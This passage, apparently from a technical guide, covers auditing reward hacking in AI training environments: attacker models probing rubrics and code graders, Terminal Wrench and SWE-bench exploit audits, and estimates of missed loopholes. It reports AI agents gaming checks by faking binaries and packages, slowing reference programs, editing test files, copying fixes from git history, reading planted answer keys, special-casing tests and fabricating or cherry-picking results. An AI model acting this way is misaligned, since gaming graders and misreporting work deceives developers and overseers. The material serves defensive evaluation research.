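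Memory keeps the attacker from repeating its mistakes. Zhong and colleagues' hacker reads why each earlier attempt in the round failed, and its prompt suggests that a small change to a failed trick is sometimes enough.

A search can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the rubric's quality. Yang and colleagues count the rounds without an accepted revision, including those where an attack succeeds but the repair is rejected. Three such rounds would end the search with a known loophole still open.

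An attacker that stops finding exploits may have missed some. One task in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the hacker-fixer study, was to write a faster program for averaging a large array on a graphics processor (GPU). After five repairs, the attacker failed three times in a row and the system labelled the task "robust". Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit, a program that did the calculation on the computer's main processor, while the grader timed only the work on the GPU. Zeng and colleagues warn that "robust" describes how the search ended and does not guarantee security.

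### Training the attacker

The attackers above are existing models that follow a prompt. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker as a policy, meaning a model that learns its behaviour from rewards. Wang and colleagues describe this attacker as a hacker policy that detects spurious correlations in learned reward models. A learned reward model is a neural network that outputs a score, typically after training on examples of which responses people preferred. If people preferred longer answers in those examples, the network may reward length even when the extra text is worthless.

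A trained attacker suits a learned reward model, which has no written criteria to read. The attacker can try many responses and learn from their scores. But training doesn't explain why some responses score highly, so an auditor still has to work out what they have in common. Training can also be slow to find a loophole. In the CHERRL experiments, it was slow to find a self-praise bias that an attacker with access to the reward's code might have noticed at once.

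### What sight of the grader adds

A blind attacker sees only the task and its working environment, while an informed one can also read the grader. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for GPUs. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the model's program, so an attacker can raise its score by slowing the reference down. On one task, an informed attacker did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

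None of 49 blind attempts on that task found the exploit, while informed attackers used it twice. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many informed attempts there were on the task, so the success rates can't be compared. They also note that a blind attacker could in principle have reached the same idea by thinking about the formula.

Zeng and colleagues offer a larger comparison on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done at a computer's command line. Each model made three attempts per task under each condition. An attempt succeeded if it got full reward and a judge confirmed that it was a cheat. These are the success rates on the original graders:

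| Attacker | Task only | Task and a list of known exploits | Task and the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

The rates are high partly because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that a weaker model could already hack, so the comparison between columns is more informative. For two of the models, a list of known exploits helped about as much as the grader's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited only from the code.

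Known exploits can quickly go out of date. When the researchers moved the Terminal-Bench graders into a separate environment, Claude Opus 5's success rate with the list of known exploits fell to 18.3%, but its rate with the code was still 96.1%. After similar changes to 53 KernelBench tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 96.9% of informed attempts but in no blind ones, so a blind audit with that model would have passed all 53 tasks.

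Real systems don't normally see the grader, so a model in training may never find a flaw that is visible only in the source code. Fixing such a flaw still takes effort and may cause the grader to reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues accept this point, since their goal is to defend against blind agents. Their prompt told informed attackers to ignore exploits they would have almost no chance of finding without the code. The follow-up dropped that restriction and assumed an attacker who already knows the defence.

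Zhong and colleagues reply that defences built with informed attacks also held up against stronger blind attackers. They used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, then tested the repairs against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacking blind. Its success rate fell from 76% to 0% on one KernelBench task and from 39% to 17% across 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. These repairs also benefited from fixes shared between tasks. Without sharing, repairs based on informed attacks still brought the KernelBench rate down to 0%, while repairs based on blind attacks left it at 20%. The difference was smaller on Terminal-Bench, where both versions shared fixes. The rate there was about 17% after repairs based on informed attacks and 22% after repairs based on blind ones.

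The reply is convincing for KernelBench and weaker for Terminal-Bench. The objection itself is also flawed, because a model in training can learn what the grader rewards from its scores on thousands of attempts, even though it doesn't read the grader. An auditor with only a few dozen blind attempts has much less information, and access to the code helps make up the difference.

A red team can also combine the two kinds of attack. Zhong and colleagues recommend letting the attacker read the grader for the first eight of ten rounds and then hiding it. The early rounds are meant to expose flaws that are hard to find, and the last two test the repaired grader under more realistic conditions.

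### An audit of terminal tasks

Bercovich and colleagues searched five collections of command-line tasks for graders that models could fool. They first ran more than 40,000 attacks on 1,860 tasks and found an apparent exploit in 395 of them. They then attacked those 395 more thoroughly and confirmed 331 as hackable. The resulting dataset, Terminal Wrench, contains 3,632 successful exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

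The most common type, with 2,243 exploits, was a solution that passed the tests but did no meaningful work. Made-up output appeared in 1,071 exploits, and an exploit could belong to more than one type. Many tasks also had several separate loopholes. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it with fake software packages, a fake process or a fake version of the program that reports the resolutions, and fixing one of these loopholes would have left the other two open.

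Two later papers from overlapping teams describe the audit. Both report 3,632 successful exploits, but they give different totals. Most of the tasks come from SETA, a large set of automatically generated environments.

| Paper | Tasks | Hackable | From SETA | From the other four collections | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
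| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The task totals differ because some of the collections overlap. Bercovich and colleagues report that 88 tasks appear in both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the original Terminal-Bench, and another 20 appear in both the original and OpenThoughts-TB-dev. Counting these 108 tasks twice gives 1,968, and counting them once gives 1,860. The June paper removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total. With the smaller total, its rate would be 17.4%, so duplicates explain only a small part of the gap between 16% and 22%.

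The rest comes from 86 additional hackable tasks in the October count, all outside SETA. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase. Double counting can't account for it, because even with duplicates included, the April paper lists only 107 hackable tasks outside SETA. The October total is also larger than the 395 tasks that went into the second stage of the April search, which produced the 3,632 exploits. The October paper must therefore have used a different counting rule or additional runs that it doesn't describe. Each rate is best cited with its task total, and the difference between them shouldn't be read as a trend.

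All three counts measure what models can do when told to cheat, not how often they cheat unprompted. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 figures also describe an older version of the benchmark. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

### Prompts for a human auditor

A person can run the same kind of search by hand, one criterion at a time. Suppose a pregnant user asks whether her mild anaemia needs treatment, and the rubric includes the earlier criterion about plasma volume, red cell mass and hemodilution. The auditor can ask:

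- What is the cheapest response that satisfies the criterion literally? Here it is the criterion's own sentence, with nothing else.
- What response would satisfy it and still be useless? A page about blood volume would do, if it never says whether she needs treatment.
- What false or harmful claim could the response add without losing points? It could say that nobody needs iron tablets during pregnancy.
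- Which part of the criterion could the response leave out and still get credit? A lenient judge may not notice if the hemodilution is missing.
- Could an invented fact earn the credit? This is a risk whenever a criterion asks for studies or figures that the judge can't look up.
- Would one stock sentence earn credit on many tasks? Advice to see a doctor often does.
- Which correct answer would fail? An answer that says the blood becomes more dilute might lose points for not using the technical term.

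For a grader that runs code, an attacker mainly asks what the check observes and how else an agent could produce it. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to add a setting to a configuration file. The test searched the file for the setting's text, so an agent passed by adding it as a comment, which has no effect. The attacker also asks what the agent can change before the grader runs, and whether the test files reveal the answer. In another task, an agent diagnosed disks by reading file names that contained words such as "healthy" and "failing".

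The auditor should write out each suspected exploit, name its defect and have the real grader score it. Somebody who hasn't seen the rubric should write an honest answer for comparison. The auditor should decide in advance how many failed attempts will end the search, perhaps three for each criterion. The failed attempts should be kept, because one of them may work after the rubric is revised.

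## Confirming exploits, counting distinct loopholes and estimating what was missed

An attacker's high score is only a candidate exploit, because the attacker may have solved the task legitimately. In Zhong and colleagues' audit of command-line tasks, a judge read the 4,848 attack runs that passed and classified 75% as cheats and the rest, about 1,200 runs, as legitimate solutions.

Researchers use three main tests to confirm an exploit. They can ask a second judge whether the work has a serious defect, compare its score with an honest answer's score, or run it alongside a reference solution.

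### Asking a second judge

Yang and colleagues have the attacker name the defect in a response of its own that got full marks, and then have a judge confirm the defect. This needs no reference solution or honest answer, so it works for open-ended questions.

The judge can confirm false exploits and miss real ones. If it mistakes a harmless quirk for a serious defect, the repair will penalize the quirk, and Yang and colleagues warn that such errors can carry over into the revised rubric. The judge also checks only for the defect the attacker names, so it can miss an exploit if the attacker names a trivial flaw and overlooks a worse one. Requiring full marks also excludes useless responses that score 0.9, which could easily outscore other responses in training.

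Zhong and colleagues checked their judge by hand on the first 49 environments with at least one confirmed cheat and found no false positives. Even in a random sample, finding no errors in 49 cases would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. They report no similar check of the runs the judge called legitimate, so the number of cheats it missed is unknown.

### Comparing with an honest answer

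Dai and colleagues' test reports a loophole unless the honest answer outscores the attacker's by at least 0.20. Nobody has to judge the answers' quality, but that also means nobody checks that the attacker's answer is bad. If the attacker ignores its instructions and writes a decent answer that scores 0.80, and the honest answer scores 0.90, the test reports a loophole that may not exist. The test can also miss a real exploit if the honest answer is strong enough to lead by 0.20 anyway.

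Nearly 99% of their rubrics counted as hackable under the generous margin, but the margin made little difference on the tasks whose rewrites they adopted. In the runs with their smaller model, the exploit outscored the honest answer on those tasks by an average of 0.43 before the repair. The honest answer was ahead on almost none of them, so a margin of zero would have flagged nearly all of them too.

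*ImpossibleRubrics* adds a second condition. In some of its tasks, no honest answer can give the conclusion the question demands, so an honest response must say the question can't be answered. An attack that matches or beats the honest answer's score counts as an exploit only if it also breaks an honesty condition written for the task. This keeps good answers from being counted as exploits, but someone has to write the condition for every task, and it covers only the faults the writer thought of.

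### Running the work against a reference solution

Code allows a more direct test, because an auditor can run the suspected exploit and the reference solution on the same inputs and compare the results. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The attacker saw the bug description, the tests it had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the fix to avoid. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

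Rajan checked each passing patch in two stages. The first compared the patch's text with the reference fix, ignoring spaces and comments, and removed any copies. In the second, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of those the issue described. The script ran on both the patch and the reference fix. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix.

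Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 of the 49 tasks. For three of these, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper did not check for reference fixes and reported 28.6%. Some of the confirmed exploits are blatant. For example, one patch inspected its callers and skipped the fix only when the caller was one of two particular tests.

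The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more. Its figures below are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker and the information it has, as well as on the tests, and Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the run. The 32.0% figure is more relevant to a model in training, because that model would not see the reference fix.

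Hiding the fix also made it more important to compare exploits with the reference. Without the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see it. If a bug needs only a small correction, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

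### Differences that are not errors

A patch can produce different output from the reference fix and still be correct. Suppose an issue requires a function that returns every matching record but doesn't specify an order. A patch that returns them in file order is as correct as a reference fix that returns them alphabetically.

The right-hand column of the table addresses this problem by counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes. This count can be too strict because it excludes patches that fix the reported case but break something else. Human review of Sonnet 4's passing patches found hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), about midway between the strict and loose rates. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so its true rate is harder to estimate.

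All of these figures come from a small sample, the first tasks in the dataset, which belong to only two of its twelve software projects. The scripts try only a few inputs, so they can also miss differences. In a second collection of tasks, R2E-Gym, Rajan could say only that between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable. The experiment had saved excerpts of the exploits instead of the whole files, so nobody could rerun the doubtful ones. An auditor should save everything needed to repeat an exploit.

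Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026 with Sonnet 5.5, making one attempt at each task with the tests hidden and one with them visible (sometimes two on the science tasks). An exploit counted only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. The attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE 1.1, 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 from Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. On another 35 SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, a patch passed but the checks were inconclusive about whether it was an exploit, so the attacker may have hacked between 23% and 58% of the sampled tasks.

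The confirmation rule can change a result even more than the attacker does, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from models' ordinary attempts at tasks on the public DeepSWE leaderboard. About 40% behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models independently agreed that 47 of the patches were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9%. Another auditing tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark, but it used different runs, models and rules.

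Testing exploits directly is a more reliable way to confirm an audit than checking whether models do suspiciously well on the flagged tasks. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models solved Sonnet 4's original 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But three of those flags were wrong, and random sets of tasks showed a gap that large 8% of the time. The 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run had a gap of 28.6 points, mostly because that set included only tasks that could be passed at all. The direct attacks and checks on SWE-bench Verified cost only $14.36 in model fees.

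### Exploits in existing training data

The same test works on data that developers have already used for training. SWE-smith, a project that creates coding tasks by inserting bugs into existing software, released 5,016 runs used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan excluded the patches that matched the reference fix and tested 873 others, one per task, from 12 software projects.

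Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches in the second group. It classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 18 as unclear and 91 as harmless, for instance because they only changed the order or format of the output. One wrong fix made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

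Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the review without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviews have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. A third reviewer, another copy of Opus 5.5, agreed with the first on 90% of a random 40 cases. But every reviewer was a Claude model, a Claude model also wrote the test scripts, and no person labelled any of the cases, so the reviewers could easily share the same mistakes.

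In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. Reference solutions can be wrong, so an audit that treats them as perfect will report correct work as an exploit.

Two other training sets gave lower rates. In the R2E-Gym data, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case from the issue, and the first review judged 5.4% to be wrong. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review found wrong fixes in 9 of 384 runs, or 2.3%. These figures measure something different from the attack rates because they come from runs the developers collected as examples of good work. Some of the wrong fixes were probably sincere attempts, but they still count as exploits here.

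### When two exploits share a loophole

After confirming the exploits, an auditor has to count the distinct loopholes behind them. A practical rule is that two exploits share a loophole if one minimal fix closes both. A fix is minimal for an exploit if removing any part of it would let that exploit work again. The fix must also let honest solutions pass, since otherwise rejecting every submission would count as a single fix for every loophole.

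To apply the rule, the auditor writes a minimal fix for one exploit and runs the others against it. Any that stop working belong to the same group as the first. An update that bundles several separate checks isn't a minimal fix, because most of the checks could be removed without bringing the first exploit back.

The virtual-display task from the terminal audit is a good test of the rule. The agent had to install a display driver so that a program called `xrandr` would report three screen resolutions. Zhong and colleagues explain how the three cheats worked:

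- Fake package: the agent builds empty packages with the names of the required software, and the system reports them as installed.
- Fake process: the agent starts a dummy process with the same name as the real display server and writes files that make the startup script appear to have succeeded.
- Fake binary: the agent replaces `xrandr` with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

The first fix in this table comes from Zhong and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

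| Fix | Fake package | Fake process | Fake binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that `xrandr` is the genuine program | Still works | Still works | Blocked |
| Compare the installed packages with the official ones | Blocked | Still works | Still works |
| Check which program the process is running | Still works | Blocked | Still works |
| Connect to the display from a separate, trusted program and take a screenshot at each resolution | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

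If the auditor considers only the first three fixes, there are three loopholes. The fourth fix closes all three with one test, because none of the cheats produces a working display. The auditor can then say there is one loophole because the grader never uses the display, even though the exploits are the same.

The broader fix isn't necessarily better. It doesn't check which driver the agent installed, so a different display program might pass. The number of loopholes depends on the fixes used to count them, so an auditor should report both.

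The same rule applies to rubrics. Two of the three false responses about Paris put it on the wrong continent, and the third gives it a population of forty. A criterion about the city's location blocks only the first two, so the three responses count as two loopholes. They count as one if the criterion rules out any false statement about Paris, because that blocks all three.

Grouping exploits by their labels is a poor substitute for this procedure. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhong and colleagues describe the three display cheats as spoofing a binary, overwriting test files and hard-coding the expected output, which doesn't match their own list. An auditor relying on labels could easily get a different count from each of the two descriptions.

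### Planting known flaws

A search that finds ten loopholes may have found all of them or only a small part. One way to estimate what it missed is to plant flaws on purpose and see how many the search finds. If the auditor plants $m$ flaws, and the search finds $k$ of them along with $n$ real loopholes, an estimate of the real total is

$$\hat N = n\,\frac{m}{k}$$

Suppose a colleague plants ten flaws in a rubric, perhaps by deleting a penalty, loosening a criterion or putting a wrong number in the answer key. The search finds six of the ten and also nine real loopholes. The estimated total of real loopholes is 9 × 10/6, or 15, so the search has probably missed about six.

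The estimate of how many flaws were missed is probably too low, because it assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Planted flaws are usually easier to find, since somebody had to think of them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows how much the result depends on which flaws are planted. In that project, AI agents write programs and mathematical proofs, and automatic checks are supposed to stop them from faking success. Philipp planted defects to see which got past the checks.

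| Planted defect | Number planted | Missed at first | Missed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof certificate | 5 | 0 | – |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden way around the proof checker | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict printed by trusted code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error in translation between tools | 39 | 0 | – |

The checks missed 14 of 61 defects, or 23%. They caught all 39 translation errors but missed 14 of the other 22 defects, or 64%. An auditor should therefore report results separately for each kind of flaw. An average is useful only if the mix of planted flaws resembles the mix of real ones.

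The zeros in the last column are also weaker evidence than they look, because Philipp wrote the repairs for these same defects. After a first repair to the code that prints verdicts, an outside reviewer invented two new variants, and both got through until a second repair blocked them. Philipp also warns that planting can test only attacks that somebody can name.

The detection rate can also depend on how many flaws are in one place. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on program files with different numbers of known security flaws. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file but only 62% when there were three. With nine flaws in a file, models typically found only three or four. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better, but the pattern suggests that an auditor who plants one flaw in an otherwise clean rubric may overestimate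 the detection rate for a rubric with many.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses planted flaws to measure how often agents cheat. It puts the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent can open, with a note telling it not to explore there, and software records every access to the files. These records identify this kind of cheating without a judge but miss all other kinds, so the measured rates are a lower bound on cheating overall. With no further warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol used the planted files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%.

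Those rates measure what agents choose to do, not how many flaws an auditor would find. They suggest that watching ordinary runs is a slow way to discover loopholes, since these models left an answer key in plain view alone more than half the time. A red team could use such a file to check its attacker. If a model told to cheat ignores the answer key, its failure to find subtler flaws is very weak evidence that none exist.

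An auditor can also plant wrong answers instead of flaws. Rajan corrupted reference outputs for 40 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks in known ways, such as adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations in the table were missing. An audit based only on attacks would have passed all five graders, because none of the one-shot attacks had exploited them and a more persistent attacker, with an hour per task, scored zero on the four it finished.

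### Comparing independent searches

Another way to estimate what was missed, called capture-recapture, needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to estimate the size of a wild population. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has tags, the first sample probably contained about half of the population. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed.

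*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. If one search finds $n_1$ loopholes, a second finds $n_2$, and $n_{12}$ appear in both, then $n_1/N$ should be close to $n_{12}/n_2$, and the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Suppose one attacker finds 12 loopholes and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The auditor can also estimate the remainder directly by multiplying the number only the first attacker found by the number only the second found, then dividing by the number both found, which here gives 6 × 4/6, or 4. Both calculations require a record of who found each loophole.

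The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every loophole is equally easy to find. Similar attackers violate both assumptions. For example, a grader might have 30 loopholes, of which 13 are obvious and 17 are beyond the reach of a particular model. Two runs of that model find 12 and 11 of the obvious ones, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 13.2 and the runs found 13 between them, so the auditor concludes that almost nothing is left, but 17 loopholes are still undiscovered.

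Separate runs do not solve this. Philipp's reviewing agents couldn't see one another's work, but nearly all used the same model, and Philipp acknowledges that separating them doesn't make their errors independent. Using models from different companies, giving only one attacker the grader's code, or pairing a model with a person is better. Even then, both searches will tend to find the easy loopholes first.

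Experience with human inspectors supports this. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software inspections don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the estimates come out too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations recommend a version called Mh-JK, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

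The simplest form of that version adds to the total found, $S$, a share of the loopholes that only one of the $t$ searches found, $f_1$:

$$\hat N = S + \frac{t-1}{t}\,f_1$$

Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5 are a real example, with hackable tasks counted instead of loopholes. The runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together they found 35 different ones, 6 of which appeared in only one run. The estimated total is 35 + (2/3) × 6, or 39 of the 49 tasks. A single run therefore probably missed about a quarter of what the same attacker could find with the same prompt. The estimate doesn't cover what a different attacker would find.

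The estimate also depends on what the auditor counts as the same loophole. In the example with 12 and 10 finds, a narrower definition might reduce the matches between the two searches from 6 to 3, which would double the estimated total from 20 to 40. With no matches, the formula gives no answer. The auditor should therefore group the exploits by their fixes before comparing the searches, and treat the result as a rough guide to whether another search is worthwhile.

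## What the output shows and what only the trajectory shows

The third step of an audit is to sort the confirmed exploits by the evidence that reveals them. Some exploits are visible in the finished work, so a better check of that work will catch them. Others produce work that an honest agent could also have produced, and differ only in how the agent produced it.

### The sorting test

Reviewers can catch a loophole by inspecting the output if some check on the delivered work distinguishes the exploit from honest work. If an honest run could have delivered the same work, they need to inspect the trajectory, because a check on the output alone would pass both runs or fail both.

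Suppose two agents submit identical ten-line bug fixes. One worked out the fix from the bug report, and the other copied it from a later version of the software. No test of the patch can distinguish the two agents. Rajan's rule of setting aside every patch that matches the reference fix is right for finding weak tests, but it would also clear the agent that copied.

A fault counts as an output fault if some check of the output could find it, even if the current grader doesn't. Invented studies, for example, are an output fault because a judge with a search tool could look for them.

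One loophole can allow some exploits that show in the output and others that show only in the trajectory. Suppose an agent can open a folder that contains the reference program. It might copy the expected answers into a lookup table, in which case its program fails on any new input. It might instead read the reference program and write an equivalent one that works on every input, so only the trajectory reveals the exploit. It is safer to sort a loophole by its least visible exploit, because an auditor who had seen only the lookup table would conclude that more tests would solve the problem.

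### Levels of evidence

There are six levels of evidence about a run, and each usually takes more effort to collect than the one before. Each has a typical exploit:

1. The final output: a response to the question about anaemia in pregnancy lists "plasma volume", "red cell mass" and "hemodilution" without making any claim about them.
2. The output under new inputs or a transformed task: an answer fits the cases that the grader tests and no others.
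3. The end state of the environment: the agent has altered a test file.
4. The actions: the agent copied a fix from the repository's history, which is the stored record of changes to the code.
5. The visible reasoning: a report describes an experiment that never took place, and the reasoning shows the agent making up the result.
6. Many runs compared: the agent ran an experiment twenty times and reported only the best result.

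An auditor can stop at the first level that separates the exploit from honest work. Sometimes reading the answer is enough. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes a WebArena task in which an agent had to work out how long a route takes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the benchmark marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes.

### Changing the task after the answer

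*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains to study answers that fit only the tested cases. The model is given descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a general rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A general rule is that trains with a red car go east. The shortcut is to write that train0 goes east, which only repeats the label. A grader that checks only whether the answer produces the right labels will pass both.

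The check tests the model's original answer on a copy of the task in which every train and car is renamed, so train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1. The colours, other properties and directions stay the same. The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the shortcut fails because the new task has no train0. An answer that passes the original task and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. This also catches disguised shortcuts, such as a rule that a train goes east if it has any car from a list of named cars.

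Each model tried 1,000 tasks across four levels of difficulty. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut on 184. A grader that checked only the labels would have scored it at about 77%. Shortcuts became more common when a model had more time to reason. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high (84 in the paper's text).

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that, as far as the researchers know, were not trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. OLMo-3 32B did have this training and also used none, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of it, used 13.

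Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train in full, by the colour and length of every car, and join the descriptions with "or". That rule would still pass after the renaming, and only a test on new trains would show that it doesn't generalise. An auditor therefore has to choose a transformation that breaks the suspected shortcut and leaves honest answers intact.

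### Files and actions

The end state of the environment includes everything the agent left behind, requested or not. After the run, a script can compare each test file with its original. An altered file shows that the agent changed the tests, but not that its solution is bad. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the time limit from the testing script. The model's program was correct and also passed the original script. Comparing files also misses any change that did not last until the end of the run.

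Copying from a repository's history may leave no trace in the files. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log`, which lists the changes in a repository, and copying the reference fixes. The more exact figure, 24.4%, is a share of all the model's runs, including failures.

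The corrected score was 76.2%, only about 5 points lower. If the model had needed the copied fix in every one of those runs, the score would have fallen to around 57%, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without copying. The record of actions shows how often an agent cheated, but estimating how much the score depended on cheating requires a new run with the loophole closed.

### Reasoning and claims about experiments

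Suppose an AI agent writes in a research report that removing one part of a model lowered the model's accuracy to 71%. If the log contains no such experiment, the claim is false. The agent's visible reasoning can help explain the error. The agent may have made up the number, misread an earlier log or forgotten to replace a placeholder, and each of these needs a different fix.

A chain of thought (the visible reasoning before an answer) that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence of an honest run. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models often did not reason about their cheating there. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated doesn't settle the matter either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI did this, the models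 called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a method for detecting when a model uses a loophole that its reasoning never mentions. The method measures how much reasoning effort an answer took, since a shortcut should need less than a real solution. It worked on mathematics and coding tasks, whether the loophole was in the prompt or in the reward model. Sorting answers by this measure also helped reveal loopholes nobody had identified before.

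### Comparing many runs

Selective reporting can be impossible to detect from any single run. Suppose an agent trains the same model twenty times with different random seeds, and the scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 2. The best score will typically be about 74. A report that gives only this score describes a real run, and an honest agent that trained the model once could have got the same number. A reviewer needs the logs from the other nineteen runs to see that 74 is misleading.

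*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems that write scientific papers. A judge receives the task, the finished paper, and the code and logs of every configuration the system tried. It looks for a test score well above the training and validation scores with no good explanation, and checks whether the system reported only the run with the best test score.

A complete log doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find the problem. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from the reports of each of three research systems, planted errors among them, and asked auditing agents to find the errors and cite evidence from the logs. One report had dropped a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this. The evidence was in the log, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

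Wang and colleagues cite a similar result by Stein and others (2026), who showed that failures can often be detected only by examining a collection of traces. An auditor should therefore keep the logs of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and record which attempts led to each reported result.

### When copying is cheating

NIST counts looking up a newer version of the code as cheating on SWE-bench Verified. A copied fix is little evidence of how well an agent would repair a new bug, which has no fix to copy. In ordinary work, copying a fix may be sensible. If a software library's maintainers have already fixed a bug, most employers would want an engineer to install that fix rather than write another.

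This is another reason to write down the purpose of the task before judging any run. In a run from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Claude Opus 5 read a planted test file that contained the full reference solution and matched its own program to it. The agent disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. A client might be quite happy with that, but the run is useless as a measure of the agent's ability.

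A written statement of intent should list what the agent may use as well as what it may not. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI corrected the rules for CVE-Bench. The old prompt barred models from looking up more details about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought downloading the source code was reasonable. The new rules allow the download, forbid published analyses and attack code, and explicitly count bringing the server down by any other route as a failure. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed its logs.

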